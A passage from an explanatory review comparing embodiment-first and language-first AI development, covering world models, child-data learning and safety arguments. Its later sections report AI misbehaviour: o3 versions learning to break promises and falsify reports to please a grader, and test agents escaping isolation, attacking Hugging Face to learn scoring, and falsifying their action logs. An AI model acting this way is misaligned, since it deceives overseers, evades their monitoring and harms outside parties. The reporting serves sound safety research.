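The encoder had up to a billion weights and learned from more than a million hours of internet video, without text. The team then froze it and trained a second predictor on less than 62 hours of video of a robot arm, along with records of how the robot's hand moved. Some of these videos showed failed attempts, and the model didn't receive rewards or the names of tasks. To move an object, it follows these steps:

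1. A person supplies a picture of the result, such as a cup in a new place.
2. The model tries out many sequences of movements in imagination and predicts the features each would lead to.
3. It keeps the sequences that come closest to the features of the goal picture, generates similar ones and repeats the comparison.
4. The robot makes only the first movement of the best plan, then takes a new picture and plans again.

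The team tested V-JEPA 2 on robot arms in two laboratories that weren't in its training data. It moved the hand to within 4 centimetres of a target. It picked up a cup and put it in the right place in 80% of attempts, and a box in 65%. Octo, a vision-language-action model adapted to the same collection of robot data, succeeded in 15% of attempts with the cup and 10% with the box. The survey *From Generation to Simulation* (2026) notes that V-JEPA 2 took about 16 seconds to plan each action, compared with about 4 minutes for a model that planned by generating video.

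These are good results for so little robot data, but people did some of the planning. For each pick-and-place task, they supplied pictures of the object in the robot's grip, near its destination and in its final position. The model was also sensitive to the camera's position. Using 11 times as many videos raised the average score on six recognition tests by only about one point, although the scores were already high.

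Assran and colleagues also connected the encoder to a language model, and the combined system answered questions about videos better than others of its size on several tests. This shows that language can be added after vision, the order the embodiment-first route proposes, although the language model had already learned language from text rather than from video. V-JEPA 2 was also trained almost entirely on other people's videos, which gave it no chance to learn from the effects of its own actions.

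Meta's V-JEPA 2.1, released in 2026, raised the success rate for grasping objects by 20 percentage points over its predecessor. *LeWAM* (Balestriero, 2026) describes a newer JEPA that learns features, predictions and movements together. It keeps the encoder from giving every input the same features by spreading them evenly in a bell-shaped distribution. Its success rate was 89.7% on tasks with a lot of physical contact, compared with 28.6% for earlier JEPAs, and 46.2% on long tasks, compared with 10.9%. It was competitive with established methods at imitating demonstrations.

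### What the new companies have shown

LeCun left Meta to start AMI Labs, where he is executive chairman. In *A toddler beats ChatGPT*, Dina (2026) reports a talk in which LeCun called language models a dead end and explained why he was building world models instead. AMI's chief executive, Alexandre LeBrun, said the company would begin with fundamental research.

The public evidence for AMI's approach comes mostly from research papers. Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026) describes papers from LeCun's circle that supported the training target JEPAs use, but also found current models brittle. ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026), a summary of a TechCrunch article, describes AMI and other leading world-model developers as secretive about their progress. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether AMI has got much further than the published work.

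Silver's company in London, Ineffable Intelligence, wants to build a superintelligence with the methods that worked in games. Kahn (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*, reports that it has hired several DeepMind veterans, and Oh is among the cofounders. Adshead (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence strikes Google Cloud deal for Vera Rubin GPU power*, describes the company's plan to build reinforcement-learning "superlearners". Its main announcements in 2026 have been about funding, staff and chips, and they give little evidence of whether its agents can learn anything general.

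Sutton co-founded Oak Lab with his former student Khurram Javed to build agents that learn continually from their own experience. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, the two call synthetic data (training data that a program generates) "a big mistake". Like Ineffable, Oak Lab has not yet publicly shown a general learner.

### Generated worlds as training grounds

An agent that learns from experience needs an environment to act in. The simulated rooms of the 2010s contained only what programmers had put in them. A generative world model can instead learn from video what places look like and how they change, then produce new ones on request.

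DeepMind's Genie 3, from August 2025, creates a world from a written description. It generates 24 frames a second, each based on the earlier frames and the latest action by the user or agent. If an agent walks forward, the next frames show the view from its new position. Someone can also type a change, such as rain or a new animal, while the agent is exploring. DeepMind has used these worlds to test and train SIMA 2, and Waymo has adapted Genie 3 to simulate rare events on the road, such as a tornado.

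Genie 3's worlds stay consistent for a few minutes, and its visual memory goes back about a minute. That is long enough to practise finding a door, but much too short to learn a job or see a plant grow. DeepMind also reported that agents can take only a limited range of actions, that several independent agents are hard to simulate together, and that the model doesn't reproduce real places accurately. When DeepMind opened a version to some subscribers in January 2026, it limited each visit to 60 seconds.

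A newer world model, World Labs' *Atlas* (2026), generates up to a minute of much sharper video. It can also rebuild a real scene in three dimensions from a few pictures, which helps developers make copies of real places for robots to practise in. World Labs trained it on text, images, video and three-dimensional scenes together, so it doesn't put experience before language.

An agent can learn the wrong lesson from mistakes in a generated world. If cups sometimes vanish when nobody is looking at them, an agent may learn to expect this or to exploit it, as Karl Sims's creatures exploited errors in his simulated physics. Genie's worlds also consist only of pictures, so an agent can't learn from them how heavy a cup is or when it will slip.

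Still, an agent can learn a useful skill this way. In 2025 Danijar Hafner and colleagues at DeepMind trained Dreamer 4 on about 2,500 hours of recorded *Minecraft* play. It learned to simulate the game, then practised by reinforcement learning inside that simulation. In the real game, it found a diamond in 0.7% of attempts. That rate is low, but the task can take more than 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions, and the agent had never practised in the real game. OpenAI's 2022 agent used far more video and practised in the game itself.

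### Learning from a child's point of view

Children are the best evidence that a learner can start with experience and acquire language from it. Some researchers therefore train models on what one child saw and heard.

In 2024 Wai Keen Vong and colleagues at New York University published *Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child*. They used 61 hours of video from a head-mounted camera that a boy in Australia wore from time to time between the ages of 6 and 25 months, covering about 1% of his waking hours. They matched 600,000 frames with 37,500 transcripts of things people said to him.

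Their model turned each frame and each utterance into a list of numbers. Training made the lists for a frame and an utterance more similar if the two had occurred together, and less similar if they hadn't. If people often said "ball" while a ball was in view, the lists for the word and for frames showing a ball gradually became similar.

The team then gave the model a word and four pictures from the child's video. It chose the right picture 62% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. A version trained with the frames and utterances shuffled did little better than guessing, so the model had learned from which frames and utterances occurred together. CLIP, a much larger model trained on 400 million captioned images from the internet, scored 67%. On pictures of unfamiliar objects against plain backgrounds, the model trained on the child's video scored 35%.

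This is a modest but real case of symbol grounding in a model without a body, though the boy's movements helped determine which images it learned from. He turned his head towards things that interested him, picked them up and held them close, and his parents often named whatever he was attending to. The model also learned from transcripts, so it didn't have to find words in continuous sound. It learned to match some common nouns to pictures, but it couldn't speak or follow an instruction.

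MIMo, a simulated infant from Dominik Mattern and colleagues in Frankfurt, can act for itself. Its original body is that of an 18-month-old, with two eyes, a sense of balance, joint-position sensors and touch sensors all over its skin. It has learned by reinforcement to reach for objects, stand up, catch a ball and touch particular parts of its own body. A 2025 version grows from birth to two years old, and its eyesight sharpens as it ages.

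MIMo comes closer than a head-camera model to the experience that Sutton and Ben Goertzel consider important. Researchers can also change one thing about MIMo at a time, for example by removing its sense of touch, which they could never do to a child. But MIMo is mainly a tool for studying development, and its published skills don't include language.

The BabyLM challenge tests what a model can learn from a child-sized amount of language alone. Since 2023, teams have competed to train the best model on either 10 million or 100 million words. The larger amount is about the most that a child is likely to meet by the age of 13. GPT-BERT, the 2024 winner by Lucas Charpentier and David Samuel, did much better on grammar than on knowledge of the world:

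| Test | GPT-BERT, 10 million words | GPT-BERT, 100 million words | People | Guessing |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Choosing the grammatical sentence, such as "The dogs bark" over "The dogs barks" | 81.2% | 86.1% | About 89% | 50% |
| Choosing the statement that fits basic facts about objects, space and people | 54.6% | 58.4% | About 95% | 50% |

A child-sized amount of text therefore seems to be enough to learn much of English grammar, but not common sense. The 2024 contest let teams replace half of the text with captioned images, but no entry beat the organisers' baseline models. Sensory experience could still help, since captioned images are a poor substitute for what a child experiences, and researchers don't yet know how best to combine images and text.

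Some early BabyLM teams had their models reread the text hundreds of times, which no child does. The 2025 rules limited models to ten readings and added a contest in which a model could learn from a larger model's feedback, much as HAL learned from its trainer.

### Child-sized data and 15 trillion tokens

Llama 3, a family of language models that Meta released in 2024, learned from about 15 trillion tokens. The following figures compare that with the data behind the other models:

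| Model | Training data | Compared with a child |
|---|---:|---|
| Vong's head-camera model | 61 hours of video | About 1% of one boy's waking hours over 19 months |
| GPT-BERT | Up to 100 million words | About one childhood of language |
| V-JEPA 2 | Over 1 million hours of video | More than 60 times as long as a four-year-old has been awake |
| Llama 3 | About 11 trillion words | About 110,000 childhoods of language |

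LeCun argues that counting words leaves out most of what a child learns from. He estimates that a four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours and that the optic nerves carry about 2 million bytes a second to the brain, for a total of roughly 10¹⁴ bytes. Llama 3's training text, at two bytes a token, comes to about 3 × 10¹³ bytes, less than a third as much.

This makes children look less efficient, but bytes are a poor measure of useful information. One second of looking at a bedroom wall is almost the same as the next, while a page of text can summarise years of experience. A child also starts with a brain that evolution has prepared for learning, whereas a new network starts with random weights. The comparison shows that far more efficient learning is possible, but not whether the efficiency comes from having a body, from watching, or from what a newborn brain already contains.

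By December 2026, no publicly known system that started with experience had come close to general ability. The best could move objects on a table, play a game or recognise some household things. V-JEPA 2 could answer questions about what it saw only after researchers connected it to a language model. None of the others had learned to hold an ordinary conversation from experience alone.

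## What each starting point means for safety

Systems that start with experience progress slowly, which some researchers would count as a safety advantage because it gives people time to study and correct a simple agent before it can do much harm. The main safety argument for starting with language is that people can read what the system is planning.

### Mistakes in a simulated world

*Virtual Embodiment*, the 2016 proposal to train agents in video games, recommended simulated worlds partly as places to work out ethical questions about AI. If a simulated dog bites a simulated child, nobody gets hurt, and the researchers can change the training and start again. The proposal reported no experiments, but Karl Sims had already corrected a small, harmless failure in simulation. His tall creatures gained speed by falling over, so he changed the test.

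Douwe Kiela and his co-authors claimed only that an agent's mistakes in simulation would do no *immediate* damage in the physical world. An agent that behaves well in simulation may still behave badly outside it. OpenAI's early vision program judged a cube's orientation far less accurately in reality than in simulation, and a robot could misjudge its distance from a real child in the same way.

Bieger, Thórisson and Wang (2015), in *Safe Baby AGI*, gave another reason to expect the early stages to be safe. They argued that any practical AGI would start out like a baby, knowing too little to charm its keepers into releasing it or to hide how clever it was. People could also step in if they saw it learning dangerous skills. They thought reading and internet access needed particular care, because a system with both can acquire vast amounts of knowledge. To prevent a sudden jump in ability, people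 would have to control access to both.

On the language-first route, much of that step happens at the beginning. A language model has learned from a large part of the internet before anyone gives it a task, so there is no long early period when it knows little and people can observe it. The most capable systems of 2026 therefore didn't begin as Bieger and colleagues expected. They had admitted that until somebody built a general system, any proposal about its safety, including their own, could rest only on "weak conjecture".

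### Raising a system among people

An early stage in which the system can't do harm is most useful if people use it to teach the system how to behave. Bugaj and Goertzel (2007), in *Five Ethical Imperatives and their Implications for Human-AGI Interaction*, considered the rule "I will not harm humans". A machine that followed this rule would also need to know which side to take when one person attacks another, and how much force to use. Telling it to serve the greater good wouldn't settle such cases, because people have used that aim to justify genocide.

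Bugaj and Goertzel concluded that no list of rules could cover every situation, so a young system should learn ethics by sharing experiences with people. Its teachers would put it in situations that call for a moral choice, then reward or reproach it. The teachers would also have to follow their own principles, because a system that learns by imitation will copy what they do. Bugaj and Goertzel thought copying people's antisocial behaviour was one of the most likely ways for such a system to go wrong.

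According to a theory proposed in 2008, a system should develop ethically in stages. Goertzel and Pitt (2012) explain in *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness* that the theory combines the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's account of how people mature, which concentrates on reasoning about justice, with Carol Gilligan's, which concentrates on empathy and relationships. A mature system would need both. Its teachers would start with everyday matters such as sharing, because a system that had never had to share anything would understand little of a lecture on justice. They would introduce abstract principles once it had some experience of balancing fairness and sympathy.

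Nobody had tested this on a system capable of learning ethics. In 2012 Goertzel and Pitt planned to have human players teach the game characters that ran on OpenCog, but had not yet done so. The characters' goals included getting energy, reducing uncertainty and seeking company, but the team hadn't chosen any of these goals to make the characters friendly. Goertzel and Pitt wrote that none of their nine methods was particularly well understood. *Infusing Advanced AGIs with Human-Like Value Systems* likewise offers only a thesis, that a system which learns human values interactively as it grows will probably adopt them genuinely.

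Goertzel and Pitt also gave a reason to doubt that an upbringing would affect a machine as it affects a child. They traced human empathy partly to an infant's physical contact with its parents and to people's ability to breathe in time with one another, both of which game characters and metal robots lack.

Raising a system among people also conflicts with keeping it in a closed world. Goertzel and Pitt noted that close human involvement is almost the opposite of confinement. A sealed simulation limits the damage an agent can do, but it also limits how many people the agent can learn from. If thousands of players teach the agent, it can pick up their worst habits and start to influence the players.

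### Goals and plans in ordinary language

The philosophers Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2023) made the safety case for language agents in *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe*. A language agent is a language model connected to files that record its goals, observations and plans in ordinary sentences. One such agent, a character in a simulated town named Sam Moore, started a day with the goal of running in a local election and spent it asking his neighbours for their votes. Anyone who opened his files could read his plans.

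Stating a goal in words can avoid some common failures of training agents with rewards. In one experiment, researchers who wanted an agent to stack a red Lego brick on a blue one rewarded it for raising the bottom of the red brick. The agent learned to flip the red brick over instead. In another, an agent learned to open chests with keys where keys were scarce. When researchers moved it to a world with many keys and few chests, it treated collecting keys as a goal in itself. A language model has learned from its training text what people mean by stacking bricks, and that a spare key is useless without a chest.

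Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini applied their argument to an estimate by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. Assuming that somebody builds AGI, he had estimated the chance that people lose control of it, with catastrophic results, by multiplying four probabilities:

0.4 × 0.65 × 0.4 × 0.95 ≈ 0.10

These are the chances that (1) safe systems are much harder to build than dangerous ones, (2) some system then encounters a situation in which it seeks power, (3) it permanently disempowers humanity, and (4) this is a catastrophe. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini thought language agents would greatly reduce the first and third and moderately reduce the second. Halving the first and third and cutting the second by a quarter lowers the total to about 1.9%. Cutting the first and third to a tenth of their original values and halving the second lowers it to about 0.05%. Because these totals differ by a factor of nearly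 40, they are more useful as illustrations of the argument than as estimates of the risk.

Text also contains a lot of knowledge about right and wrong. Goertzel (2023), in *AI Now Predicts Human Ethical Judgments Quite Well*, found that models such as GPT-4 were good at judging everyday actions by common moral standards, and decent at predicting how people with different outlooks would judge them. He had once expected a machine to need a long upbringing to acquire such knowledge. But a model can predict that people will disapprove of an action and still take that action.

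The same text describes lying, theft and fraud, and training a network to predict that text rewards the network for learning how they work. OpenAI's InstructGPT, for example, explained how to steal without getting caught. This shows that the model had the knowledge, but not that training on text about deception makes a model inclined to deceive. Another objection is that a system that reliably follows instructions will also follow criminals' instructions. Kirk-Giannini replied that the original argument was only about people losing control of a system.

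A harder problem is that a model's written reasoning may leave out what drives its behaviour. In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues found that a hint in a question could lead GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 to a wrong answer, which the models then justified without mentioning the hint. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini replied that language agents wouldn't receive such hints, and that GPT-4 didn't make this mistake when they tested it.

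Later evidence is harder to dismiss. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's monitoring of Claude Opus 4.8 during reinforcement learning. In about 5% of the training episodes Anthropic sampled, the model's internal activity suggested that it was taking account of the program grading it, even when neither the instructions nor its written reasoning mentioned grading.

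Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini also assumed that nobody would tell the language model it was steering an agent, so it would have no reason to slip its own aims into a plan. Developers now train models specifically to act as agents. The two philosophers foresaw some of the pressure behind this change, warning that developers would have a reason to return to reinforcement learning if language agents did worse than agents trained that way.

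### How reward changed o3

When developers train a language model by reinforcement learning, a grader, usually an automated program, scores its answers. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, a model that pursues high scores behaves just like one that does what they intended. Højmark and colleagues, at OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research, found a way to tell the two apart. They took four versions of OpenAI's o3 from different points in a single training run, which aimed to improve its abilities and included no safety training. They then tested each version as follows:

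1. They generated thousands of fictional documents, such as memos and news articles, in which the grader prefers one thing and OpenAI's leadership prefers the opposite. The documents didn't describe how AI models behave, so the model couldn't simply copy an example.
2. They trained one copy of the model on these documents and another copy on documents with the two preferences swapped.
3. They gave both copies the same task. If the model follows the grader, its behaviour should change when the grader's preference does.

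The researchers could have stated the grader's preference in the instructions, but a capable model might have recognised this as a test.

In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a certain editing tool, and then had to choose between keeping the promise and completing the job. The table shows how often it broke the promise:

| Version of o3 | Grader prefers a finished task, leadership prefers honesty | Grader prefers honesty, leadership prefers a finished task | Difference |
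|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version was very honest when it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty, so it could have looked trustworthy in an ordinary safety test. The result was similar in a second task, in which the model could succeed only by falsifying reports.

The team also tested harmless choices, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks in code. Across 14 sets of tasks, the later versions sided more with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented European law. Choices among the other three changed comparatively little when the grader wasn't involved, so the later versions hadn't just become more responsive to the documents in general.

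This is good evidence about one training run of one model, mostly on short programming tasks. It doesn't describe the version of o3 that OpenAI released, and the team had to adjust its method extensively to get reliable results. But it weakens the argument from readable goals. Even if developers write "be honest" in plain English, later rewards can train the model to be honest only when honesty scores well.

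### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing tens of thousands of agents on computer-security tasks and intended each to work in isolation. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days at OpenAI's offices investigating what happened, and they report their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Some tasks were impossible by mistake, and agents that couldn't solve theirs looked for other ways to get a passing score. About 1,200 agents found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, an outside company that hosts AI models and data, mainly to learn how the test was scored.

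These agents got out of a test environment and broke into another company's computers, even though none of them had a body. A simulated room is also a program on a computer, so an agent's mistakes stay inside it only if the isolation works. A simulated dog that has learned only about balls and food bowls is unlikely to get out, because it has learned nothing about computer networks. But an agent such as DeepMind's SIMA 2 enters a game with a language model's knowledge. The safety of a virtual world as a test site therefore depends partly on what the agent has already learned.

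Knowing human norms didn't stop the agents either. Their written reasoning showed that they recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task, but joined because it would help the other agents cheat.

The investigators could work this out because the agents reasoned in ordinary language, which gives Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini some support. But readable plans protect people only if somebody reads them in time and the records are genuine. The attack still went on for days. At least 20% of the agents in the investigators' data showed a clear interest in tampering with the records of their own actions, and about 7% of the records that Wijk and colleagues checked contained some falsified actions, all on a small scale.

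### The starting point and the reward

The starting point affects what a system knows at first and how easily people can follow its plans. A young embodied agent knows little about people or computers, so it is easier to contain, but it can't explain what it is doing. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini thought the future would be much less safe if advanced systems moved physical objects directly without stating their plans in words. Google's RT-2 falls in between because it wrote a short plan in English before the string of numbers that moved the robot.

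Pursuing a score at the expense of the intended goal seems to come mainly from training by reward. In 2016 OpenAI described an agent trained on a boat-racing game that gave points for hitting targets along the course. The agent stopped racing and circled a lagoon, hitting the same targets repeatedly. It had no language, but the same problem appeared in o3, which had language and no body. Language made the problem harder to contain, though. The boat-racing agent couldn't represent the people who had designed its reward, whereas OpenAI's test agents could discuss how their grader worked and organise hundreds of others to find out more.

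Starting with a body doesn't avoid this problem unless the training also avoids reward. Meta's V-JEPA 2 learned to move objects without rewards, but David Silver and Richard Sutton want agents to learn from rewards throughout their lives. Even the careful upbringing that Goertzel and Pitt planned would have used rewards. Their system would have started with a bias towards seeking its teacher's approval, so it could have learned to please the teacher instead of learning to be good.

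Reward training is a plausible cause of the attack on Hugging Face, since the agents focused on the scoring, but this is still uncertain. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR, the evaluation organisation where Wijk and Cotra work, wants investigators of such incidents to check whether particular reinforcement learning runs reinforced the behaviour. Checking this for the Hugging Face attack would require access to OpenAI's training records and to versions of the models from before and after those runs.
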